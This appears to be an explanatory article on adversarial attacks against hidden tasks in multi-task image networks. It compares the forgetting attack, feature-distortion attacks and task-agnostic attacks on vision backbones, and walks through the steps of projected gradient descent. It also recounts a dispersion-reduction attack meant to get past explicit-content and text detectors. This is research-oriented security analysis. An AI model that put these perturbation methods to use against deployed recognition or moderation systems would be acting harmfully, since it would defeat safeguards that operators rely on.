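# Adversarial attacks on hidden tasks in multi-task networks

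## Multi-task networks and adversarial perturbations

A multi-task network is a neural network that performs several tasks on the same input. A large shared part turns the input into a list of numbers, and a small output layer for each task turns those numbers into an answer. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input, usually too slight for a person to notice, that makes a trained network answer wrongly. In an attack on a hidden task, the attacker wants one task to fail but has neither its output layer nor labelled examples of it, and so can use only the shared part and the other tasks. Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning*, posed the problem in this form and proposed a method for it.

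In one of Zhe and colleagues' scenarios, a face-recognition system controls the entrance to a building. Visitors know that it checks their identity, but not that the same network also estimates personal attributes, which the operator collects. A visitor may want the gate to open as usual but the attribute estimates to be wrong. Suppose the network identifies the face and judges whether the person is smiling and whether they are wearing lipstick. The researchers used both attributes, among others, in their experiments. In this example, lipstick is the hidden task.

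### One backbone, several heads

The shared part of the network is the backbone, written B. It turns an image x into a feature vector B(x), a list of numbers that describes the image. Each task i has a head, written H_i, which turns the feature vector into an answer. The network's output for task i is therefore

F_i(x) = H_i(B(x))

The gate runs the backbone once for each visitor and passes the same B(x) to all three heads. In their experiments, Zhe and colleagues use ResNet-18, a widely used image network with 18 layers, as the backbone. Each head is a single linear layer, which multiplies each feature by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant. Nearly all the computation happens in the backbone.

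Researchers call this design hard parameter sharing, and the survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) describes a shared encoder with task-specific heads as its most characteristic form. In soft parameter sharing, the alternative, each task has its own parameters and the networks exchange features, so the total model size grows roughly in proportion to the number of tasks. *Multi-Task Learning for Sparsely-Labeled Time Series* (2026) reports that hard sharing is still the most widespread choice, but warns that it may increase interference between tasks.

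Training works on all the tasks at once. Each task has a loss L_i, a number that grows as the head's answer departs from the correct label y_i, and the training procedure adjusts the network to lower a weighted sum:

L = λ_1 L_1(H_1(B(x)), y_1) + … + λ_n L_n(H_n(B(x)), y_n)

The weights λ set how much each task counts. Zhe and colleagues set them all to 1. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025), a public toolkit for analysing faces, instead learns the weights during training, because losses for gaze angles and emotions come in different units and the datasets differ greatly in size.

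The lipstick head appears in only one term of this sum, so only lipstick errors change it. The backbone appears in every term, so each training step adjusts it as a compromise among all the tasks. If a developer deletes the lipstick term and keeps training, the sum no longer protects the features the lipstick head depends on.

### Why developers share a backbone

The early argument for sharing layers between tasks was that it improved accuracy. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) compared separate small networks, one per task, with a single network whose outputs shared one hidden layer. In a simulated road-following problem, Caruana added eight side tasks, such as locating the centre line and the edges of the road, to the main task of choosing a steering direction. The steering error was about 16 per cent lower than that of the best separate network. Both kinds of network trained on the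 same images, but the extra labels led the shared hidden layer to represent the road better.

Not every task gained. Caruana also observed that some hidden units can end up serving only one or a few tasks, because the weights from those units to the other outputs stay small. This matters for hidden tasks because an attacker has some room to spoil a task's features and leave the rest alone if the task has those features largely to itself, but much less room if every task depends on the same features.

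*SwinFace* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a single network that recognises faces and performs 42 other tasks, such as detecting smiles and lipstick. Its tasks share a backbone of 28.5 million parameters. One output network of about 1 million parameters handles recognition, and eleven of about 3.5 million each handle the other tasks in groups. The total is about 68 million parameters, compared with roughly 380 million if each of the twelve output networks had its own backbone. SwinFace was also 0.78 percentage points more accurate at detecting smiles than a network trained on that task alone.

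The tasks also require conflicting features. Recognition needs features that stay the same whether or not a person smiles, while expression analysis needs features that don't depend on who the person is. Qin and colleagues reduced this conflict by letting the attribute and expression heads use features from four different depths of the backbone. Zhe and colleagues use a simpler design in which every head receives only the final feature vector, so their results apply most directly to that design.

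Training a strong backbone takes a lot of data and computing time, so it is also convenient to download one that somebody else has trained. *Learning to Branch for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) notes that most earlier work on multi-task learning started from such off-the-shelf networks. Zhe and colleagues say that many developers leave the downloaded backbone unchanged and train only the heads. If the builder of the gate did this, a visitor could download an identical copy of the gate's backbone.

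How often that happens is less clear. Hu and colleagues took a backbone that already had training in face recognition, and for 5 passes through the data they did train only the heads. They then unfroze the backbone and adjusted everything together for another 15 passes. Someone who held only the original download would have a close relative of the finished backbone. (In this particular case it would hardly matter, since the finished toolkit is itself open-source.)

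### Perturbations and the budget

An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image x, and the network receives x + δ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so with ε = 8 a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of at most about 3 per cent of the full range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use such a limit as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and they say that better measures of visual similarity would be worth having. The limit also assumes that the attacker can edit the image itself. A visitor standing in front of a camera cannot directly control the pixels, so the gate is more a convenient illustration than a realistic target.

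Changes this small can work because an image has so many pixels. A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels, the size that SwinFace takes, contains 37,632 values. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each value increases. An attacker who shifts every value by ε in the direction that increases the loss raises it by approximately ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. This total can be large enough to change the network's prediction even when each value contributes very little.

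The fast gradient sign method does this in one step. Its weakness is that the gradient describes the loss accurately only close to the current image, and one jump to the edge of the budget may go astray. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
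3. Move every value by a small step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Clip: bring any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to that limit, and keep all values between 0 and 255.
5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, one round is

x_(t+1) = clip(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)))

With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel value that increases in every round reaches its limit after four rounds, and clipping cancels the fifth increase. The method is called "descent" even though the loss goes up, because it descends on the negative of the loss. To make a quantity smaller, such as the distance between two feature vectors, the attacker can use the same loop but subtract the sign of the gradient instead of adding it.

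Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD's result depends on its starting point. For each of five images, taken from a set of handwritten digits and a set of small photographs, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget. The loss levelled off quickly, and its final values were close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. However, the 2017 experiments used the ordinary classification loss of a single-task network. An attack that aims at a chosen feature vector optimizes a different loss, so the result about random starts may not hold for it.

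### What the shared backbone gives an attacker

To run standard PGD against the lipstick task, an attacker needs the gradient of the lipstick loss, which requires both the parameters of the lipstick head and the correct label. If the task is hidden, the attacker has neither. But an attacker who has the backbone's parameters can compute how each pixel affects each feature, and can run the same loop on any objective that depends only on B(x).

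This goal is useful because any change to B(x) reaches every head, including one the attacker has never seen. If the features change by d = B(x + δ) − B(x), the score of a linear head with weights w changes by w · d, the sum of each feature's change times the head's weight for it. The lipstick head cannot correct a corrupted feature because the features are its only information about the image.

A perturbation can reach a head without changing its answer, though. Suppose a gate uses just two features, with values 3 and 1 for a certain visitor. The smiling head answers "yes" if the first feature is above 2, and the lipstick head answers "yes" if the second is above 0.5, so both answer "yes". A perturbation that shifts the features to 2.8 and 0.2 leaves the smiling answer unchanged but flips the lipstick answer to "no". In a real network, different heads put weight on some of the same features,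 and an attacker who cannot see the lipstick head's weights does not know which shift would change only the lipstick answer.

Experiments on larger vision networks fit this picture. In *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) attacked one task at a time in a network that labels the objects in indoor scenes, estimates depth, and estimates which way surfaces face. Attacks on the object labels or on depth did only limited damage to the estimates of surface direction. The researchers also compared networks with different amounts of sharing and found that attacks carry over between tasks more readily when the tasks share more parameters. Sharing therefore spreads harm between tasks, but unevenly, and an attacker needs this unevenness to damage one task without damaging the others.

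### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's rapid and drastic loss of earlier learning when it trains on something new. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 first demonstrated it in connectionist networks, the small neural networks that psychologists used as models of memory. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes one of the original experiments, in which a network that had mastered the 17 sums involving the number one began to learn the sums involving two. Its score on the first set fell from 100 per cent to 20 per cent within five rounds of training, to 1 per cent after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth.

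McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff attribute catastrophic forgetting to the single set of shared weights, which also lets such networks generalise. Limited capacity does not explain the forgetting, because the same network can learn both the old and the new task if training alternates between them (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*).

The gate's network would forget the lipstick task if someone trained its backbone further on only identity and smiling and the backbone's features became less useful to the lipstick head. Zhe and colleagues use this effect in their forgetting attack. They let a copy of the backbone forget the hidden task, then search for a perturbation that makes the original backbone produce the copy's features.

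How much a network forgets varies widely with the network and its training. Today's language models still forget, according to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026). But *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting in large pre-trained models that control robots, even though they were trained on one task after another. It credits this partly to the models' size and partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own actions. ResNet-18 is far smaller, and the attacker fine-tunes it on labelled examples, so it has neither protection.

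## What it means for a task to be hidden

To use the forgetting attack against the gate, an attacker needs a copy of the gate's backbone and photographs labelled for identity and smiling. A threat model sets out such assumptions about what the attacker can see, what data they have and what they want to achieve. Zhe and colleagues use an unusual threat model in which the attacker knows most of the network in detail but has no access to one head.

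### The attacker's access and aims

White-box access means that the attacker knows a component's parameters. With black-box access the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, and with no-box access they can't do even that. Earlier studies assigned one of these levels to the network as a whole, so a hidden head made everything else hidden too. Zhe and colleagues assign a level to each part:

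- The attacker has white-box access to the backbone.
- The attacker has white-box access to the heads of the visible tasks in some experiments and black-box access in others.
- The attacker has no-box access to the head of the hidden task.
- The attacker has images with correct answers for the visible tasks, but no labels for the hidden task.

An attacker can have images relevant to the hidden task without having its labels. In the experiments, the attacker's images are a tenth of the dataset that also supplies the network's training images. These photographs show people with and without lipstick, but the attacker isn't told which are which.

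The aim has two parts. For an image x, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ within the budget such that

F_hidden(x + δ) ≠ y_hidden

F_visible(x + δ) = y_visible, for every visible task

Here y is the correct answer, and any wrong answer to the hidden task counts as a success. At the gate, the network should still recognise the visitor and judge the smile correctly, but give the wrong answer about lipstick.

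Zhe and colleagues measure success by comparing each task's accuracy on clean images with its accuracy on perturbed ones. A strong attack causes a large drop on the hidden task, while good preservation means only a small drop on the visible tasks. They call this preservation stealthiness because an operator who sees the visible tasks working has less reason to suspect anything.

These averages are less strict than the two conditions above, which must both hold for the same image. Suppose an attack makes the lipstick answer wrong on 60 per cent of images and leaves each of four visible tasks right on 90 per cent. If no two visible tasks fail on the same image, 40 per cent of images have a visible error. The attack could then meet both conditions on anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent of images.

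### How the assumptions compare with those of other attacks

Attackers without access to a network often train a surrogate, a second network that stands in for the real one. They compute a perturbation against the surrogate and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the real network. This approach doesn't require the real network's parameters, but training a surrogate for a particular task normally requires labels for that task. The table condenses a longer comparison by Zhe and colleagues and describes each attack in its standard form.

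| Attack | Access to the network | Data needed | Works on a hidden task? | Built to spare other tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary white-box attack, such as PGD | Parameters of the backbone and the target head | Labels for the target task | No | No |
| Ordinary black-box attack through a surrogate | Outputs of the target task | Labels for the target task | No | No |
| Surrogate attack without access to the target | None | Labels for the target task | No, because the labels are missing | No |
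| No-box attack on features in general | None | Unlabelled images | Yes | No |
| Attack on a visible task in the hope that the harm spreads | Backbone and visible head | Labels for that visible task | Yes | No |
| Forgetting attack | Backbone and visible heads | Labels for the visible tasks | Yes | Yes |

The forgetting attack therefore requires much more access than a no-box attack. The extra access lets the attacker spare the visible tasks, because checking that a task still works requires labels and some access to its head. The forgetting attack is most comparable to the attack on a visible task, which starts from the same access and the same kind of data.

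### Four meanings of "hidden"

An attacker may lack access to a task's head, lack labelled examples of the task, not know which task it is, or not know that the network performs any further task. Each kind of ignorance protects the task to a different degree. Zhe and colleagues formally assume that the attacker lacks the head and the labels. Their scenarios, in which a system secretly profiles people, also involve a task whose existence is unknown.

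A missing head does little to protect the task if the attacker has the backbone and suitable labels. The attacker can compute B(x) for photographs labelled for lipstick, train a linear head on these features, and attack that substitute head with ordinary PGD. Its weights will differ somewhat from those of the gate's lipstick head, but both heads detect lipstick from the same features, so a perturbation that fools one has a fair chance of fooling the other. Zhe and colleagues exclude this attack by withholding the labels. They did not run it for comparison, so their experiments don't show how much the missing labels hinder the attacker.

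Labels for the attributes in their gate scenario would not be hard to find. Zhe and colleagues took labels for sex, lipstick and smiling from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, and a visitor who suspected that the gate was estimating gender could download the same collection. The assumption that labels are unavailable fits better when the hidden task is specific to the operator, such as a private score for how likely a visitor is to spend money, or when the attacker does not know what to look for.

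The forgetting attack doesn't require any idea of what the hidden task is, because it fine-tunes the network only on the visible tasks. The procedure is the same whether the hidden head detects lipstick or estimates age. But an attacker who hasn't identified a hidden task can't choose which one to damage. If the gate has hidden heads for both lipstick and age, the attack may damage one, both or neither, and the attacker sees no output from which to work out which.

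Zhe and colleagues hid one task at a time. On CelebA they used five attributes, so the attacker always had labels for four visible tasks and targeted the fifth. The gate scenario is closer to the reverse, with identity as the only visible task and several attributes hidden. With fewer visible tasks, the attacker has less to fine-tune on and fewer tasks on which to check that performance is preserved. The experiments do not cover this arrangement.

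An attacker who only suspects that a hidden task exists can still run the attack. Doing so takes effort and may do some damage to the visible tasks, and the attacker has no way of learning whether it worked.

### Who would have the backbone

White-box access to the backbone is the most demanding assumption. Zhe and colleagues justify it by arguing that people use public backbones unchanged because fine-tuning is laborious and expensive. They cite the popularity of ResNet-18 and the language network BERT, whose paper has nearly 100,000 citations. Citation counts show that researchers use a network widely, but they don't measure how many keep its parameters unchanged.

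A visitor who worked out which frozen public backbone the gate uses would still need labelled data for the visible task. If the identity head distinguishes between enrolled employees, this data would be photographs of other employees labelled with their names, which a colleague might have but a stranger probably wouldn't. Black-box access to that head could also provide little information, because the visitor may see only whether the gate opens.

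The experiments appear to describe a different gate. Zhe and colleagues never state whether they froze their ResNet-18 or trained it, but several details point to training on all the tasks, including the hidden one:

- The training loss they give for the multi-task network depends on the backbone as well as the heads.
- They used 90 per cent of the data to train the target network, and describe the attack as starting from a network "well-trained" on every task.
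- They describe the hidden task as knowledge that the backbone has and then loses in fine-tuning.

If that reading is right, the attacker in the experiments had the parameters of a backbone that its owner had trained on the hidden task. An attacker could download those parameters only if the owner had published them. Frozen public backbones therefore make the attacker's access plausible, but the experiments measured the attack's success on a different kind of backbone, one trained with the hidden task's labels.

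The attack might still work on a frozen backbone. A lipstick head trained on general-purpose features depends on some of them, and an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the backbone for other tasks may well disturb those features. But nobody trained them to represent lipstick, so "forgetting" would mean something weaker, and we can't assume that the results for a trained backbone also apply here.

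A backbone that the owner has privately fine-tuned poses the opposite difficulty. It contains whatever the owner trained into it about the hidden task, but the attacker has only the public original. Call the original B₀ and the gate's version B. The attacker can find a perturbation δ that moves B₀(x + δ) towards a chosen feature vector, but B(x + δ) may not move in a similar way. Zhe and colleagues' experiments didn't test whether a perturbation transfers to a backbone that has been trained further, as OpenFace 3.0's was, because the attacker always had the exact backbone.

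In their other scenario, a phone's voice assistant listens for trigger words and secretly estimates the speaker's gender and age, the number of people in the family and the topics of conversation. If the whole network runs on the phone, a skilled owner might extract the backbone, but could probably extract the secret heads as well, and then the tasks would no longer be hidden. The assumptions fit only if the phone computes the features and sends them to a company server that holds the secret heads. Live speech is also harder to alter than a stored photograph, because PGD needs the complete input before it can compute a perturbation. Zhe and colleagues tested only images.

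Collaborative training is a better match than either scenario. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios and colleagues, 2025) describes systems in which many people or organisations jointly train one backbone while each keeps its own data and, in some designs, its own head. A participant who computes training updates locally must have the backbone's parameters. They also have one head and the labels for one task, but know nothing of the other participants' heads or labels. The backbone has learned from everyone's tasks, as it apparently had in Zhe and colleagues' experiments. A malicious participant would still need a way to get altered images into someone else's system, and would have one visible task to work with instead of four.

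### Whether the backbone reveals its tasks

A backbone trained on a hidden task may carry traces of it. Abascal and colleagues tested whether someone who can only query a backbone, and sees nothing but feature vectors, can tell if a particular task was part of its training. They call this task inference and define it as a game:

1. A challenger trains a backbone on a set of tasks.
2. The challenger flips a coin to decide whether to pick a task from that set or a new one from the same general population of tasks.
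3. The attacker receives a batch of samples from the chosen task and the backbone's feature vector for each.
4. The attacker guesses whether the task was in the training set.

The researchers distinguish an attacker whose batch consists of the actual training samples from one who has only fresh samples of the same task. They first compare the two in a simplified problem where the "backbone" is just an average. Each of T tasks has its own mean, a list of d numbers that varies around a common mean μ̄ with variance σ̄². Each task contributes N samples, which vary around the task's mean with variance σ². The challenger publishes μ̂, the average of all the samples. The attacker computes the average μ_B of the batch and then

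z = (μ̂ − μ̄) · (μ_B − μ̄)

If the task played no part in the published average, the expected value of z is zero. If it did, its samples pulled μ̂ slightly in the task's own direction, and μ_B lies in that direction too. The expected value is then

(d/T) · σ̄² with fresh samples

(d/T) · (σ̄² + σ²/N) with training samples

The extra term σ²/N comes from features specific to the individual training samples, which also affect the average. With eight samples per task and equal variances, this term makes the signal one eighth stronger. Both signals shrink as the number of tasks grows, because each task then has less influence on the average.

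For real networks, Abascal and colleagues rely on the fact that a trained backbone tends to produce related feature vectors for samples of the same task. One of their attacks measures how much each feature varies across the batch. The other takes the dot product of the feature vectors for every pair of samples and averages the absolute values. Neither attack uses the network's parameters or heads, and neither requires the attacker to train comparison networks. Each guess takes about a tenth of a second on one graphics card.

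The experiments used two definitions of a task. In some, each task was a person, with a head adapted to that person's data, so the attacker was trying to determine whether a person's data had been used in training. In others, each task was a separate problem, such as detecting one facial attribute, which corresponds to a hidden task at the gate.

The researchers divided CelebA's 40 labelled facial attributes into 20 that the network learned and 20 that it did not. Each task had at least 1,024 images. The network combined a ResNet-50 backbone with linear heads. The attacker received either 16 training images or 8 fresh ones. They trained the network eight times and ran the attack 128 times on every attribute.

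The text experiments used posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The network learned to detect 70 topics, such as Python, and another 70 served as the comparison. Each topic had 1,024 posts, and the attacker had 32 training posts or 16 fresh ones.

The table shows the pairwise attack's accuracy when the attacker guesses "in training" for the half of the tasks with the stronger signals. Random guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

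| Dataset | What a task is | Accuracy with training samples | Accuracy with fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | One person | 80% | 52.4% |
| CelebA | One facial attribute | 68.9% | 52.5% |
| Stack Overflow | One user | 98.7% | 58.2% |
| Stack Overflow | One topic | 87% | 85.9% |

A stricter threshold, which flags only the tenth of tasks with the strongest signal, gives similar results. With fresh samples, the attacker correctly flagged 19.6 per cent of the trained Stack Overflow topics and wrongly flagged 0.2 per cent of the others. For facial attributes, the figures were 13.5 and 6.6 per cent. With training images, the attacker flagged 22.8 per cent of the trained attributes and none of the others.

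When each task was a person, the attacks worked far better with training samples than with new ones. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the variance attack on CelebA detected 61.2 per cent of the people in the training set from training photographs and 2.9 per cent from new ones. On Stack Overflow, the pairwise attack detected 98.5 per cent of users from training posts and 8.2 per cent from new ones.

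Abascal and colleagues attribute the small gap for Stack Overflow topics to the network having to perform well on the topic in general, not just on its training posts. That can't be the whole explanation, because the network also had to perform well on facial attributes, where fresh images were barely better than random guessing. Posts about one topic may have more in common than photographs of people who share one attribute. The result on facial attributes is the relevant one for a visitor at the gate, and it offers little help unless the visitor somehow has the operator's training images.

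The attacker also can't use the test to discover a task that nobody has thought of, because it requires samples of the suspected task, such as a batch of posts about Python. To use the percentile thresholds, the attacker must also rank the suspected task against many others, about half of which were in training in these experiments. Someone who suspects only one task would first have to collect others for comparison.

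This fits awkwardly with Zhe and colleagues' assumptions. A person with enough lipstick photographs to test for a lipstick task nearly has a labelled dataset, and could train a substitute head instead of relying on forgetting. If the gate uses a frozen public backbone, task inference cannot detect a lipstick head even if one exists, because training the head never changed the backbone.

### Secret functions without an ordinary hidden head

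A backbone can also support a task it was never trained on. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) found that a network trained only to classify faces by gender also learned to recognise identities and races, including races absent from the training data. They call this overlearning, and showed that someone can repurpose such a network for a new task without the original data. The gate's operator could therefore add a lipstick head years after training the backbone, so evidence that lipstick was not a training task would not rule out a lipstick head today.

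Removing the unwanted information from the features is difficult. Song and Shmatikov found that for some tasks censoring the attributes does not prevent overlearning. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that when the correct answers to the intended task are inherently uncertain, any features useful for that task must also leak information about something else. One of their examples is a provider that receives a face image to verify identity and misuses it to infer race. The proof doesn't guarantee that the features will leak information about lipstick in particular, or enough of it for a working head.

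Some secret functions have no separate head. *Honest-but-Curious Nets* (2021) considers a server that trains a classifier to predict one attribute openly while encoding another, sensitive attribute in the same outputs. The user sees an accurate prediction ŷ, and the server applies a secret function G to ŷ to recover the sensitive attribute. If the gate's identity scores carried lipstick information in this way, an attack that left every score unchanged would not remove it. The visitor would have to change the scores while keeping the final decision, which the condition F_visible(x + δ) = y_visible allows but does not require.

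An attacker can't count on finding a secret task by inspecting the parameters either. *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (2020) describes how to embed a secret network in the spare capacity of a public one. Without a secret key, the combined network performs like a random one on the secret task, and the paper includes a proof that detecting the secret network is computationally infeasible. But the two tasks share no features, so the design is a poor fit for the forgetting attack, which works by changing features that the hidden head shares with the visible ones.

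### When the attacker is the person being profiled

In the gate scenario, the "attacker" is a visitor, and the operator is acting in secret. Zhe and colleagues give privacy as the visitor's motive, so the same two goals describe a defence. A visitor who registers by uploading a photograph could alter it beforehand so that the system still matches the face but misreads the attribute. Unlike censoring the features, this doesn't require the operator's cooperation, although the visitor needs access to the backbone.

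Once the gate identifies a visitor, the operator can look up their age or gender in a staff record, or reuse an estimate from an earlier, unaltered photograph. The perturbation is therefore more useful for hiding things that change from day to day, such as whether someone is smiling or wearing lipstick, than for hiding the stable attributes in Zhe and colleagues' scenario.

Making the hidden answer wrong is also different from making it uninformative. For a yes-or-no attribute, an estimate that is always wrong reveals as much as one that is always right, because an operator who notices the pattern can reverse it. A person seeking privacy would want the estimate to be unrelated to the truth. If half the visitors wear lipstick, such an estimate would be right about 50 per cent of the time, whereas an attacker trying to cause as many errors as possible would aim for an accuracy of zero.

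## Attacks that disrupt the shared features as a whole

Since every head takes the same features as input, an attacker can try to harm the hidden lipstick task by changing the features B(x) so much that the lipstick head's output will probably be wrong whatever its weights are. The attacker needs the backbone's parameters and the image, but no labels or heads. Such attacks are task-agnostic because they disrupt the features without regard to any particular task.

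### Pushing the features away from the clean ones

The neural representation distortion method, or NRDM, moves the features as far as possible from their original values. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, introduced it. If B_k(x) is the feature map at layer k, the grid of numbers which that layer computes from the image, the objective is

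maximise ‖B_k(x + δ) − B_k(x)‖₂, with no pixel value changed by more than ε

The double bars stand for Euclidean distance. The procedure resembles PGD, with two differences. The first step adds random noise, because the distance is zero at the clean image and the gradient gives no useful direction there. Each later step is as large as the whole budget ε, and clipping then brings any values that exceed the budget back within it.

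Naseer and colleagues expected the damage to carry over between tasks because networks trained on large image collections learn general features, which developers then reuse for tasks such as detection and segmentation. They also noticed that an ordinary iterative attack can reduce a classifier's accuracy to zero while barely changing its internal features, and that the resulting images are then less likely to fool other networks. Attacking the features directly avoids this problem.

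NRDM's inventors used a middle layer of VGG-16, an older network with 16 layers. Distorting several layers at once took much more computation and brought no notable gain. They also reported that Inception and ResNet networks did not allow enough distortion within the budget for this type of attack. Zhe and colleagues compare their own method with NRDM on a ResNet-18 backbone, where NRDM may therefore be weaker than on VGG-16.

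### Flattening the feature map

Lowering the contrast of a photograph makes the objects in it harder to recognise. Dispersion reduction does something similar to a feature map:

minimise std(B_k(x + δ)), with no pixel value changed by more than ε

Here std is the standard deviation of all the values in the map. Zhe and colleagues write that the attack maximises the standard deviation, but their formula maximises its negative, which minimises it. The formula is correct and matches the original definition by Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*.

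Lu and colleagues explain why flattening should harm a task with a simplified model, in which a linear head with weights w scores a feature vector a. A small step of size α that reduces the standard deviation changes the score, up to a constant factor, by

−α · Cov(w, a) / Std(a)

The covariance Cov(w, a) is positive when larger features tend to have larger weights. This is usually true when a head strongly recognises something in an image, so flattening lowers its score. The argument does not depend on what the head recognises.

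It does depend on the alignment between weights and features, which a correct answer doesn't guarantee. In the earlier example, the two features were 3 and 1, and the thresholds for "yes" were 2 for smiling and 0.5 for lipstick. Complete flattening changes both features to 2. The answer for smiling, the visible task, changes to "no", but the lipstick feature rises, so the answer for lipstick, the hidden task, stays "yes".

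Flattening also tends to make a yes-or-no answer uninformative rather than wrong. If every photograph's final features collapsed to the same flat vector, the lipstick head would give the same answer for every visitor, and it would still be right for some of them.

Lu and colleagues computed perturbations with a budget of 16 on public image classifiers and tested them on other networks that detect objects or label the regions of an image. Detection scores were 52 per cent lower than under the best competing attack, and segmentation scores were 31 per cent lower. The attack did most damage when it flattened middle layers, because the budget limits how much the spread can shrink near the input, and the spread is already small near the output. An earlier version of the attack, from *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Jia, Lu and colleagues,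 2019), also worked against four commercial Google services, including one that detects explicit content and one that reads text.

Those attackers had a harder starting position than the attacker at the gate, who has the exact backbone, and they had a different goal. Lu and colleagues consider criminals who post sexual images with web addresses embedded in them and must get past an explicit-content detector and a text reader at the same time. Their attack is meant to make every task fail.

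### Attacking a visible task and hoping the harm spreads

An attacker who has a visible head and labels for its task can run ordinary PGD against that task:

maximise L_j(H_j(B(x + δ)), y_j), where j is a visible task

The perturbation has to pass through the backbone, so it may also damage the hidden task. Unlike NRDM, this cross-task attack depends on a particular head.

A single step shows what decides whether the harm spreads. Let g_smile be the gradient of the smiling score with respect to the pixels, and g_lipstick the same for lipstick. To lower the smiling score, the attacker changes every pixel value by −α · sign(g_smile). The lipstick score then changes by approximately

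−α · g_lipstick · sign(g_smile)

If the two scores depend on the same pixels in the same way, both fall. If they depend on different pixels, the lipstick score hardly moves. If they depend on the same pixels in opposite ways, the lipstick score rises, and an existing "yes" answer becomes more secure. The attacker can't compute g_lipstick, so they don't know which case applies.

Zhe and colleagues report that cross-task attacks work better when the two tasks behave similarly. An attacker who doesn't know the hidden task can't pick the visible task most similar to it, so the researchers attacked each visible task in turn and averaged the results.

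### Attacks on pre-trained vision backbones

Developers now build many image applications on large public backbones, often called vision foundation models. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) attacked 18 of these models in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. For their first comparison, they froze the public backbone DINOv2 and trained only the heads. Zhe and colleagues cite the same arrangement to justify the attacker's access.

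The attack changes the direction of the feature vector:

minimise cos(B(x + δ) − μ, B(x) − μ)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The vector μ is the average feature vector over a set of training images. In some backbones all the features lie far from zero in roughly the same direction, so even two unrelated images can appear similar unless μ is subtracted. Subtracting μ helped only a little. On one backbone, accuracy under attack was 6.2 per cent with the subtraction and 9.2 per cent without it, and on three others the difference was at most half a percentage point.

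Pulfer and colleagues ran PGD for 50 steps with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale (8/255 when pixel values run from 0 to 1). They also set the overall distortion to a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 2.5 per pixel value. To compare the attack with one designed for a particular task, they define its relative efficiency as

η = 100 × (score under task-agnostic attack − clean score) / (score under task-specific attack − clean score)

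An attack's efficiency is 0 per cent if it does no damage and 100 per cent if it does as much damage as the task-specific attack.

The backbones are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. They compute a feature vector for each patch, called a patch token, and one for the whole image, called the class token. The table gives results for the smaller of two DINOv2 models. It reports accuracy for classification and the average overlap between predicted and true regions for segmentation. Relative efficiency is in brackets.

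| Attack | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Task-agnostic, on the class token | 7.9 (92%) | 19.2 (86%) |
| Task-agnostic, on the patch tokens | 0.1 (100%) | 11.6 (97%) |
| Task-agnostic, on both | 2.0 (98%) | 13.3 (94%) |
| Specific to classification | 0.0 (100%) | 19.8 (85%) |
| Specific to segmentation | 40.6 (58%) | 9.2 (100%) |

The last two rows are also cross-task attacks if the other task is treated as hidden. The harm transfers well from classification to segmentation but much less in the other direction. This may be partly because an attack on classification often leaves object outlines almost intact and changes only the labels, which is enough to ruin a segmentation score. An attacker who could see only the segmentation head would leave a hidden classifier right 40.6 per cent of the time, whereas disrupting the patch tokens would leave it right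 0.1 per cent of the time. The task-agnostic attack does not need a suitable visible task.

The same method harmed performance in quite different applications. PaliGemma, in the table below, combines a vision backbone with a language model, and the attack used only the backbone.

| Task | Measure | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding photographs of the same building, small DINOv2 | Average precision, easy setting | 82.1 | 0.6 |
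| The same, largest DINOv2 | Average precision, easy setting | 85.2 | 7.4 |
| Classification from written labels, CLIP | Accuracy | 55.95 | 0.03 |
| Image captions, PaliGemma | CIDEr, a similarity to human captions | 131.4 | 16.4 |
| Yes-or-no questions, PaliGemma | Accuracy | 95.9 | 76.0 |
| Questions with a number as the answer, PaliGemma | Accuracy | 72.5 | 38.7 |
| Other questions, PaliGemma | Accuracy | 76.9 | 41.6 |

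Accuracy held up best on yes-or-no questions. A model that can no longer use the image can still guess one of two answers, and the wording of a question may hint at the right one. The hidden attributes in Zhe and colleagues' face experiments are also yes-or-no tasks, so near-zero accuracy on tasks with many possible answers is a poor guide to how much accuracy a head that predicts lipstick would lose.

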